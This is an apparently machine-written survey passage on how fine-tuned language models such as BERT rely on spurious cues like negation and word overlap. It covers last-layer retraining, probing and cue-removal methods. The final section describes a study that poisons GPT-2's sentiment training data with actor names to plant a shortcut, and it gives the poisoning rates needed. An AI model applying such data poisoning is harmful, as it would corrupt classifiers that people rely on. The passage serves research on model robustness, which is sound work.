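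On MultiNLI, the class-balanced head is 4.5 points worse than the fully trained network. Negation still predicts contradiction in the held-out data, so relying on it helps the new head fit that data. The cue may help the new head more than it helped the old one, because the encoder fits its training pairs closely but makes more errors on the held-out pairs, which leaves more for the cue to correct. SELF and DFR both beat the fully trained network by about 1.5 points, which is no more than that network's standard deviation.

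*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses the network's own mistakes in place of group labels. It trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the head on the other 20%, giving example i the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}$$

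Here p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, and β is one divided by the number of examples in the class. With γ = 0, the formula only balances the classes. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 counts 37 times as much as one in the same class with p̂ = 0.95. A penalty on the distance between the head's new and old weights keeps it from concentrating on the hard examples at the expense of the rest.

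AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on the 16 groups of CivilComments. Qiu and colleagues compare these results with published scores of 67.9% and 57.4% for standard training, and 74.7% and 70.1% for DFR. AFR comes within 1.4 points of DFR on both benchmarks, using group labels only to choose γ and the penalty strength and to decide when to stop. When group labels were scarce, AFR beat DFR on three of four datasets.

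AFR's gain on MultiNLI cannot come from class balance, so its extra weight on mistakes must matter. A rough calculation from the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported for BERT shows how this could work. Among the pairs that BERT would get wrong, about 40% of those with a negation word are contradictions, as are 38% of those without one. In the full training set, the shares are 76% and 30%. Negation words are still rare among the mistakes, but they no longer predict the label well, so a head trained mainly on the mistakes would gain little from relying on them.

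### Is the held-out data special, or only better balanced?

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) also reported what they called a "free lunch". They split the training set at random, trained the network on one part, and then fitted a class-balanced head to the other. This beat class-balanced training on the whole set by up to 17 points in worst-group accuracy, even though both parts had the same group imbalance.

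Hill and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that study, first suspected that retraining helps because of *neural collapse*, the tendency of long-trained networks to map all training examples of a class to nearly the same vector. That vector would mostly reflect the large groups, and the head would inherit their bias. Held-out vectors would not have collapsed, so a head fitted to them could find the boundary with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest examples. Under some conditions, that boundary also has the best worst-group accuracy.

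To test for collapse, they measured

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where K is the number of classes, the first matrix is the covariance of the vectors around their class means, the second is the covariance of the class means themselves, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure goes to zero as the classes collapse. It did not approach zero for BERT on either text benchmark, even after more than three times the usual training. New heads were also still far from the largest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. On CivilComments, a group's smallest margin was almost unrelated to its accuracy (correlations between −0.14 and 0.06), and on MultiNLI the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.50. Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

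They then tested whether group balance explains the gains. Keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data fixed, they varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, separately for the training data and the held-out data. A new head generally improved on full training only if its held-out data had better group balance than the training data. On CivilComments, a head fitted at a given ratio scored almost the same as a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.99 on CivilComments and between 0.74 and 0.87 on MultiNLI. With only five ratios, any two scores that rise with group balance would be highly correlated, so the nearly equal scores on CivilComments are stronger evidence than the correlations.

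Without any balancing, retraining the last layer did no better than standard training on any of the four benchmarks. On MultiNLI, standard training also beat every class-balanced version of last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, class-balanced retraining matched the accuracy of the best class-balanced network, even when it started from a network that had collapsed. This explains much of the "free lunch" in the earlier study, which trained its baseline with upsampling. Upsampling does badly on CivilComments, so retraining the last layer had a lot of accuracy to recover.

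Hill and colleagues conclude that new heads help mainly because the data used to train them are better balanced across groups, and that class balancing and AFR work by improving that balance indirectly. They leave open how better balance changes the weights on core and spurious features. The threshold example suggests that those weights may need to change little on CivilComments. One could check this by keeping the old head's weights, refitting only the constant it adds to each class score, and comparing the result with DFR.

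### How much weight should the rare class get?

Balancing the classes exactly may not go far enough when the held-out set is small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for a simplified last layer. It has two classes with equally spread normal distributions, a squared-error loss and no spurious feature. If π₊ is the share of the rarer class, π₋ the share of the other, and δ the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples, the weight on the rarer class should be

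$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term balances the classes, and the second corrects for limited data. This weight puts the threshold midway between the two classes, so they have the same error rate.

Half of the CivilComments validation set is 22,590 comments and BERT's vector has 768 coordinates, so δ is 0.034. The formula gives a weight of about 9.2, compared with 7.9 for plain class balancing. With 5,000 comments, the weight rises to 23. With fewer than about 3,400, no weight is large enough to make the two error rates equal. These figures probably overstate the correction, because many of BERT's coordinates are correlated, which makes the effective number smaller.

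Stromberg and colleagues tested the theory only on photographs, such as images of straight and non-straight hair. As predicted, the best weight was larger when there were fewer examples per coordinate. For two equally common classes, the formula always gives a weight of 1, which fits the finding that class weights do nothing on MultiNLI. The theory also favours weighting over discarding data, because discarding leaves fewer examples per coordinate, which raises the error on both classes.

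### Does whitening help?

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, attribute part of the problem to the scale of the encoder's features. A linear head is usually trained with a penalty on large weights. A feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to change the score, so it incurs little penalty. The penalty therefore favours spurious features if they vary more than core features.

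Whitening removes this advantage. It centres the vectors and then rotates and rescales them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In these new coordinates, the loss of an ordinary head without whitening is

$$L(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\!\left(y_i\,v^{\top}z_i\right)+\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where z is the whitened vector, v holds the head's weights on it, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is the original variance in each direction. If a spurious direction has a variance of 25 and a core direction has a variance of 1, using the spurious one to the same extent costs 25 times less. Fitting the head to whitened vectors replaces every λ with 1, so the two cost the same. The standardisation step in DFR does not achieve this, because it rescales each coordinate separately and leaves the correlations between them.

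Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned networks on each benchmark, then fitted heads to the networks' vectors without using group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untreated vectors and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference for BERT or DeBERTa, a newer, similar model, and did not significantly change the results of DFR or AFR. It slightly lowered the score of a third method, NeuronTune, which removes coordinates associated with errors before refitting the head. The study did not include CivilComments.

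Whitening made the MultiNLI head rely on directions with lower variance, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need it to judge entailment. Dataset size may also matter. If no linear head can separate the classes perfectly and the penalty is negligible, rescaling the vectors does not change the best head's predictions. The penalty has less influence on MultiNLI, which has more than 200 training examples per coordinate, than on Waterbirds, which has about two.

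## Does the encoder learn the features that the task needs?

DFR retrains only the last layer, so it can use only the features the encoder already produces. Because it scores roughly 70% on MultiNLI's worst group, BERT's encoder must capture usable information about how two sentences relate. That information could come from pretraining, as much of the useful information does on Waterbirds, or from fine-tuning on the biased MultiNLI pairs.

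### Before and after training on MultiNLI

Izmailov and colleagues fitted DFR heads to four language models, once on the pretrained encoder and once after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI for five epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

| | New head, no fine-tuning | New head, after fine-tuning | Original head, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
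| BERT-base | 37.4% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| BERT-large | 34.4% | 76.6% | 70.6% |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5% | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | 61.8% | 84.8% | 81.2% |

On MultiNLI, a new head trained on BERT's pretrained vectors does hardly better than guessing. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network scored 88.2% without fine-tuning and 92.9% with it, so pretraining alone supplied 89% of the final improvement over guessing. On MultiNLI, it supplied only 10% for BERT-base and 55% for DeBERTa-large.

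One likely reason is that ImageNet training teaches a network to name objects such as birds, whereas entailment is a relation between two texts. BERT's pretraining consists largely of filling in missing words, which does little to train the encoder to summarise that relation in a single vector.

Fine-tuning on biased text data therefore teaches the encoder much of the core feature. The negation shortcut is available throughout training on MultiNLI, yet this training doubled the worst-group accuracy that a new head could reach on BERT-base. Examples from the rare groups do not seem necessary for this, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.0% with an encoder trained without them.

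"Builds" may be too strong a word, however, because BERT's head receives only one vector, the output for a marker at the start of the input. The pretrained model could hold the relevant information in the vectors of individual words, or in a form that a linear layer cannot read, and fine-tuning might mainly make it available to the head. Rajaee and colleagues avoided relying on that single vector by putting a blank between premise and hypothesis and having BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without fine-tuning, BERT got 42.0% of the MultiNLI development pairs right. The wording of the prompt may have lowered the score, but this result also suggests that BERT has little ability to judge entailment before fine-tuning.

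These comparisons date from 2022, and Izmailov and colleagues did not run theirs on CivilComments. Pretrained vectors might do better on that dataset, because toxicity often depends on single words.

### What pretraining contributes

Fine-tuning doesn't get far by itself either. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a BERT-base on MultiNLI from random weights:

| Starting weights | Average, original head | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
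|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| Pretrained on English books and Wikipedia | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages | 80.5% | 62.1% | 72.0% |

BERT-base with a new head scores 4 points above guessing after pretraining alone, 12 points above after fine-tuning alone, and 40 points above after both. Pretraining apparently gives the encoder knowledge of words and grammar that is of little direct use for the task but lets it learn the task from about 200,000 pairs. The choice of pretraining text matters much less than whether the encoder is pretrained at all.

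Izmailov and colleagues found that, on most of their image datasets, a network's average accuracy predicts how well a new head will do on the worst group. The same is true of the four language models. Their average accuracies with the original heads are 82.3%, 84.6%, 88.9% and 90.2%, and worst-group accuracy with new heads rises almost linearly with these figures. Anything that stops the encoder from learning the task also lowers worst-group accuracy. A moderate penalty on large weights made little difference to BERT-base, which reached 74.6% on the worst group with a new head, but a penalty ten times stronger reduced this to 39.9%, close to the level without any fine-tuning.

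Pretraining has a similar effect on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained each model on MultiNLI for 20 epochs. A BERT-base with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS, which is no better than guessing. Pretrained BERT-base scored 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4%, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT. It also did far better than BERT in Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, where it did not rely on the surface signs of contradiction that BERT relied on.

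### Missing syntax or a missed connection?

BERT's failures on HANS could mean that its encoder never learned the grammar that the pairs require. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, set out two explanations:

- *Representational inadequacy*: pretrained BERT lacks some of the necessary syntactic information.
- *Missed connection*: BERT extracts the syntactic information but does not use it for inference, because few MultiNLI pairs show that it matters.

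Both explanations could be true, each for different constructions. There was already some evidence for a missed connection. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier probes had recovered semantic roles, such as who followed whom, from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

The two explanations predict different results from adding a few training examples of a single construction. If BERT has the syntax but missed its connection to the task, a small number should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If it lacks the syntax, it will need many examples of each construction, and the improvement will not spread.

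Min and colleagues took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object. They paired, for example, the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set, at most about 0.3% of the data. Some of the labels are wrong, since "the buyer met the seller" does entail "the seller met the buyer", but accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

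On the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, average accuracy rose from 28% to 73% with the largest set. The 28% is an average over the 100 BERT runs described earlier and the 73% is an average over 15 runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. The next table breaks the overlap pairs down by construction. Its third column shows whether the words of the hypothesis appear in the same order in the premise, based on the paper's example of each construction.

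| Construction | Correct label | Same order? | Without added pairs | With 1,215 added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | No | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | Non-entailment | No | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | Non-entailment | No | 33% | 83% |
| Two people joined by "and" | Non-entailment | No | 45% | 81% |
| Passive | Non-entailment | Yes | 1% | 13% |
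| Passive | Entailment | No | 100% | 67% |
| Clause taken out of a relative clause | Entailment | No | 98% | 76% |
| Two people joined by "and" | Entailment | Yes | 83% | 66% |
| Relative clause | Entailment | Yes | 99% | 89% |
| Prepositional phrase | Entailment | Yes | 100% | 86% |

The added pairs only swapped subjects and objects, yet accuracy rose by 50 points on non-entailed relative clauses and by 48 points on prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues take this as support for a missed connection, meaning that BERT represents the syntax but had not learned to use it for the task. Passives are the exception, and Min and colleagues think BERT may lack the syntax for those.

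A simpler rule, answering "entailment" only if the words keep their order, would explain part of this pattern. A model that followed only this rule would do well on the first four rows and fail on non-entailed passives, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". It would also fail on the HANS pairs for the subsequence and constituent heuristics, whose hypotheses are unbroken stretches of the premise, and BERT's accuracy on those did stay low, at 23% and 18%. But it would score near zero on entailed passives and on clauses taken out of relative clauses, where BERT still scored 67% and 76%. So the added pairs seem to have taught BERT something about grammar as well as a cruder sensitivity to word order.

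On passives, the augmented model rejected only 13% of the false hypotheses. It accepted the other 87% but only 67% of the true ones, so it was less accurate than guessing.

Adding 1,215 pairs built from passives to the training data left accuracy on the non-entailed HANS passives at 1%. This is weaker evidence for inadequacy than it looks, because the added pairs had an active premise and a passive hypothesis, while HANS has the passive in the premise. Training on pairs with a passive premise would have been a fairer test.

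The swaps also lowered accuracy on entailed overlap pairs from 96% to 77%, so part of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from answering "non-entailment" more often. Averaged over both kinds, accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. A mixed set of 405 swaps and passives did slightly better, with 92% on entailed pairs and 64% on non-entailed pairs.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the pairs were built. When Min and colleagues kept the original MultiNLI premise and swapped subject and object only in the hypothesis, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs reached 44%. The original premise usually has some different words, so these pairs provide less training signal for cases where all the words match. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label gave 35%, which was not reliably better than no augmentation.

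### How quickly the overlap bias appears

If the missed connection comes from MultiNLI, the bias should be absent before fine-tuning. These are the full figures from Rajaee and colleagues' few-example test, mentioned earlier, which used the same fill-in-the-blank prompt:

| MultiNLI examples | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
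| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 0.1% |

After 32 training examples, BERT labels nearly every HANS pair as entailment, although its accuracy on MultiNLI has barely improved. After 512 examples, it classifies ordinary pairs much better but still gets almost every non-entailed HANS pair wrong.

A sample this small would contain only a few pairs with full word overlap, since these make up about 0.6% of MultiNLI. BERT probably learns the broader pattern that overlap tends to go with entailment and extends it to pairs with full overlap. Drawing the examples evenly from four ranges of overlap weakened the bias but did not remove it. With 512 examples drawn this way, accuracy was 86.8% on entailed pairs and 15.8% on non-entailed pairs, and it varied by more than 10 points between runs.

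Full fine-tuning partly reverses this. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT scored 29.3% on non-entailed HANS pairs after training on all of MultiNLI, so the encoder or the head must learn something from the later examples that it does not learn from the first few hundred.

### The role of rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models learn to generalize beyond the word-overlap shortcut from the training pairs that contradict it. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, amounting to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, like a model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference.

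They conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few examples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that a few hundred swaps improved accuracy on several other constructions. But the removed 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of them had at least one new word in the hypothesis. Removing them also strengthens the link between overlap and entailment in the remaining data. The drop therefore can't be attributed to the 727 pairs alone.

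In their debiasing experiment, Rajaee and colleagues found that extra training on selected pairs still helped BERT without the counterexamples, and they read this as evidence against Tu and colleagues. The counterexamples mattered more for RoBERTa. Its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 48.2% to 69.7% with all the selected pairs, but only to 60.8% without the counterexamples (the 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap). Both models had already trained on all of MultiNLI, including the counterexamples, before the extra training began. The experiment therefore shows that a model need not see the counterexamples a second time, whereas Tu and colleagues' models never saw them.

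Counterexamples also take longer to learn. In Tu and colleagues' runs, BERT's accuracy levelled off after about three epochs on MultiNLI but kept rising until about the tenth on HANS. (On MultiNLI's negation groups, by contrast, Izmailov and colleagues found that a new head reaches about its best accuracy within five epochs.) Longer training helped little in a later test. When Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of three, accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 29.3% to 32.6% for BERT, which is within the spread between runs, and stayed at 48.2% for RoBERTa.

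The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, and every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. They did the same with PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions in which swapped words change the meaning. Accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. The perfect HANS scores are weak evidence that BERT had already learned the syntax, because a model can also get them by learning the templates used to generate the pairs.

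### Ease of extraction

Lovering and colleagues propose more generally that whether a model adopts the core feature depends on how many counterexamples the training data contain and how easily the model can extract that feature compared with the spurious one.

They measure ease of extraction by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits a first block of values without any compression, trains a classifier on it, uses that classifier to compress the next block, and so on:

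$$\mathrm{MDL}=n_1\log_2 2-\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}\!\left(y_{n_j+1},\dots,y_{n_{j+1}}\mid x_{n_j+1},\dots,x_{n_{j+1}}\right)$$

Here y is 1 if input x has the feature and 0 if not, m is the number of blocks, and θ_j is the classifier trained on the first n_j examples. Encoding the right value takes about 0.01 bits if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.99, and one bit if the probability is 0.5. A feature that the model learns quickly and accurately therefore has a low MDL. Relative extractability is MDL(spurious) divided by MDL(core), so a high value means the core feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

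This differs from decodability because Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change as it learns the feature. Pretrained BERT could have a feature that no linear head can read from its output vector until the network is fine-tuned a little.

The first experiments used small networks and strings of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network did not rely on the 2 once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples were common.

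The main experiments used 20 sets of artificial English sentences, and the task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one set, the core feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" keeps the spurious feature but makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the new sentence is a counterexample. Lovering and colleagues raised the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which a fine-tuned model became almost perfect.

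The easier the core feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed before it used that feature. The rank correlation across the 20 sets was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was clearly the easier one, models used it even without any counterexamples. When it was much harder, the spurious feature prevented models from learning it, even though they could learn it in isolation.

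This account fits the HANS results. Word overlap is easy to detect, and BERT starts using it within a few dozen examples. Subject and object roles are harder to extract, and they help with few pairs in MultiNLI. But Lovering and colleagues did not measure MDL for overlap and syntax in MultiNLI, and their training sets had only about 2,000 sentences. A 0.1% share of counterexamples is two sentences in a set that size but nearly 400 pairs in MultiNLI, so their thresholds may not apply there. They also note that their results are correlational and do not show that greater extractability causes a model to use a feature.

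*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that GPT-2 also favours more extractable features when it learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, in tasks involving sentiment and toxicity. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites a 2022 study in which the extractability of gender predicted gender bias in classifying biographies and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that the measure is harder to extend to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

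## Is the shortcut in the encoder or in the head?

In most experiments on MultiNLI and CivilComments, replacing the head without changing the encoder raises worst-group accuracy, so at least part of the problem is in the head. Whether the encoder contributes depends on the cue. An actor's name in a film review can be removed from a network with little damage, but the parts of BERT that detect word overlap also help it compare sentences correctly.

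### Three ways for an encoder to hold a cue

"The shortcut is in the encoder" can mean several things. For a cue such as a negation word, there are three possibilities:

- *Present but unused*: the encoder's vector contains the cue, but the head gives it no weight. The model then has no shortcut.
- *Overweighted*: the vector contains the cue and the core feature separately, and the head gives the cue too much weight.
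- *Mixed in*: the encoder has combined the cue with the core feature, so the head cannot use one without the other.

Researchers have three tools for telling these apart. They can fit a probe that predicts the cue from the vector, fit a new head on group-balanced data, or intervene on the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. The possibilities predict different results:

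| | Probe for the cue | New head | Removing the cue from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present but unused | succeeds | changes little | changes little |
| Overweighted | succeeds | corrects the errors | corrects the errors |
| Mixed in | succeeds | corrects some errors at most | also harms the task, unless done before the mixing |

The probe succeeds in every row, so its success alone doesn't show whether a shortcut is in the encoder or the head. Training a new head is more informative, but a partial recovery in accuracy is ambiguous. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy after DFR was still 7 points below the average, and either mixing or harder sentence pairs could explain that gap.

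The answer also depends on where we say the encoder ends. BERT has a small *pooling layer* between its last main layer and the classifier. This layer transforms the vector for the marker at the start of the input, and fine-tuning changes its weights. We count it as part of the encoder because the head receives its output. If the pooling layer mixed a cue into the core feature, that would count as an encoder problem, even though it happened one step before the head.

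### Measuring how easily a probe finds the cue

A probe's accuracy depends on how much data it gets, and with enough data it may find even a well-hidden cue. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how many bits it takes to transmit the probe's labels. They use the block-by-block code from the previous section. Lovering and colleagues let the whole network adapt to the feature, but in probing the encoder stays frozen and only the probe learns.

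The result is easier to read as a *compression*, the cost of sending the labels without any model divided by the cost with the probe:

$$C=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

n is the number of labels, K is the number of possible values, and L_online is the length of the code in bits. A compression of 1 means the probe did not shorten the code.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two encoders. With either encoder, a probe eventually gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, at which point each label takes 0.074 bits to encode. With the first encoder, the probe guesses for only the first 20 examples, at 1 bit each, so the code length is 20 + 980 × 0.074, or about 93 bits. With the second, it guesses for the first 500, and the code length is about 537 bits. The final accuracies are equal, but the compressions are 10.8 and 1.9. Voita and Titov note that the code length is related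 to the area under the learning curve, which plots the probe's accuracy against the number of examples.

### Debiasing makes word overlap easier to decode

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov applied this measure to the output of BERT's pooling layer. For the overlap cue, they combined the MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise with an equal number of other pairs, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. They compared BERT before fine-tuning, after standard fine-tuning and after several kinds of debiasing, with five runs each.

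The table shows three of their eight debiased models. *Confidence regularisation* trains a model to imitate a standard model whose predictions have been made less confident wherever a weak model does well. The other two use the product of experts and the debiased focal loss described under HANS.

| | Compression, overlap cue | Probe accuracy | Non-entailed HANS overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
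| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9 ± 18.8% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3 ± 4.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2 ± 14.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0 ± 5.8% |

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI raises the compression from 1.9 to 3.2, and the strongest debiasing raises it to 4.9, while accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rises from 38.9% to 74.0%. Overlap is therefore easiest to extract from the vectors of the model that relies on it least. Encoding each label takes 0.53 bits before fine-tuning, 0.31 after it, and 0.20 with debiasing, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about two-thirds of the total drop.

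All eight debiased models had higher compression than the standard one. Raising the focal loss exponent γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, also made overlap easier to decode. The debiased vectors were not easier to decode in general. When Mendelson and Belinkov probed for nine other properties, such as verb tense and sentence length, most differences between debiased and standard models were within the spread between runs.

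The paper does not establish why this happens. One possibility is that a model has to recognise full overlap to treat such pairs differently. A strong focal loss can even teach a model that overlap is evidence *against* entailment, which would also require the encoder to represent overlap.

The finding is less consistent than the title suggests. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression than the standard model but did better on HANS. Across the debiased models, the correlation between compression and improvement was 0.36 for overlap on MultiNLI and 0.75 on SNLI. Mendelson and Belinkov report seven such correlations, each over six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level on its own.

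### The negation cue

The one negative correlation, −0.257, is for negation on MultiNLI. Compression for this cue was 1.57 before fine-tuning, 2.42 after, and between 2.60 and 2.85 with debiasing. So debiasing made negation, too, easier to decode, but the models with the most decodable negation were not the most robust.

The robustness test explains much of this. Mendelson and Belinkov used MultiNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and these involve many cues besides negation. The standard model scored 76.7% on these pairs, and the debiased models scored between 75.6% and 77.8%. With such small differences and only seven models, a correlation of −0.257 is indistinguishable from zero.

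Izmailov and colleagues measured the same cue differently. They used DFR to predict whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, instead of predicting the label, and recorded worst-group accuracy on that task:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.9% | 83.6% |
| BERT-large | 57.6% | 81% |
| DeBERTa-base | 77% | 80% |
| DeBERTa-large | 66.4% | 68.3% |

Negation became much easier to decode from the two BERT models, but its decodability hardly changed in DeBERTa-large, which had the best worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI of the four models. A probe found negation with 94.9% accuracy in the vectors of a BERT-base trained on MultiNLI from random weights, but that model did worse than guessing on its worst MultiNLI group. Better encoders may combine individual words into a representation of meaning, which would make the words harder to decode than in an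 encoder that learns little else.

The two studies' results differ for pretrained BERT-base. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe scored 52.8%, barely above guessing, while the probe here scored 69.9% on a stricter measure. They used a different probe and 27 negation words, including "not" and its contractions, while the MultiNLI benchmark uses four. After fine-tuning, the scores are close, at 85.2% and 83.6%.

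This rise is not typical of image models. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to decode from many networks during training on CelebA, and that the background showed no consistent trend on Waterbirds. One reason may be that negation is part of a sentence's meaning, so a model needs it to get many pairs right.

### Why decodable does not mean used

DFR freezes the encoder and retrains only the head, so a probe on the encoder's vector gets the same score before and after retraining. The new head may rely less on the cue even though the cue is just as decodable from the vector.

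An encoder can also hold information that is of no use to any head. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a part of MultiNLI in which the main verbs of both sentences were always in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

The probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one of their recurrent networks, an older design than BERT, and 82.9% on the same network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, which the network received before it saw MultiNLI. In a comparison on the full training set, replacing these with random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

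BERT starts with far more pretraining than these networks, so a probe may well find cues in its encoder that its head does not use. If a cue becomes easier to decode during fine-tuning, pretraining cannot explain the increase, but showing that the predictions depend on the cue still requires an intervention.

### Removing a cue from the final vector

One kind of intervention deletes the cue from the encoder's output and then fits a new head. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, did this some years before their work on whitening. Their method works as follows:

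1. Fit two linear classifiers to the vectors at once, one for the cue and one for the label, and force their directions to be perpendicular.
2. Repeat this to find further directions. Count a direction as part of the cue only if it predicts the cue better than it predicts the label.
3. Delete the cue directions. If the columns of V are those directions, with length 1 and perpendicular to each other, the new vector is

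$$\tilde z=(I-VV^{\top})\,z$$

4. Fit a new head to the new vectors.

Deleting the cue direction is harmless only if it is perpendicular to the core feature's direction. Suppose the two classes are centered two standard deviations either side of the boundary along the core direction, which gives an accuracy of 98%. Deleting a perpendicular cue direction leaves this accuracy unchanged, but deleting one at 30° to the core direction halves the distance and lowers accuracy to 84%. A new head that ignores the cue would also be limited to 84% in the second case.

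The text experiment used MultiNLI with two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis as an artificial cue. The task was only to classify whether each pair was a contradiction. The new method beat older ways of deleting a cue on Waterbirds and CelebA, especially when the correlation was strong, but it did only about as well as the best of them on MultiNLI. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes the cue and the core feature overlap in BERT's vector.

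In another experiment that fits this suspicion, they fine-tuned BERT on text without exclamation marks, so it could not learn to link them to the label. The method could then delete the cue without lowering accuracy. This suggests that the two features become mixed when the cue predicts the label during fine-tuning. But the evidence is indirect, and they had first compressed BERT's 768 coordinates to 100, which may have made the features harder to separate.

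### Tracing a shortcut through GPT-2

Other interventions act on components inside the encoder. Each layer of BERT and GPT-2 has two kinds of component. *Attention heads*, which are unrelated to the classification head, move information from one word's vector to another's. *Feed-forward layers* transform each word's vector separately.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in GPT-2 and traced it through these components. The task was to classify short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In a small share of the training reviews, they replaced the actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Replacing names in 0.3% of the training set lowered accuracy by about 33 points on test reviews that contained the actor paired with the opposite label. At 1%, the models misclassified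 nearly all such reviews.

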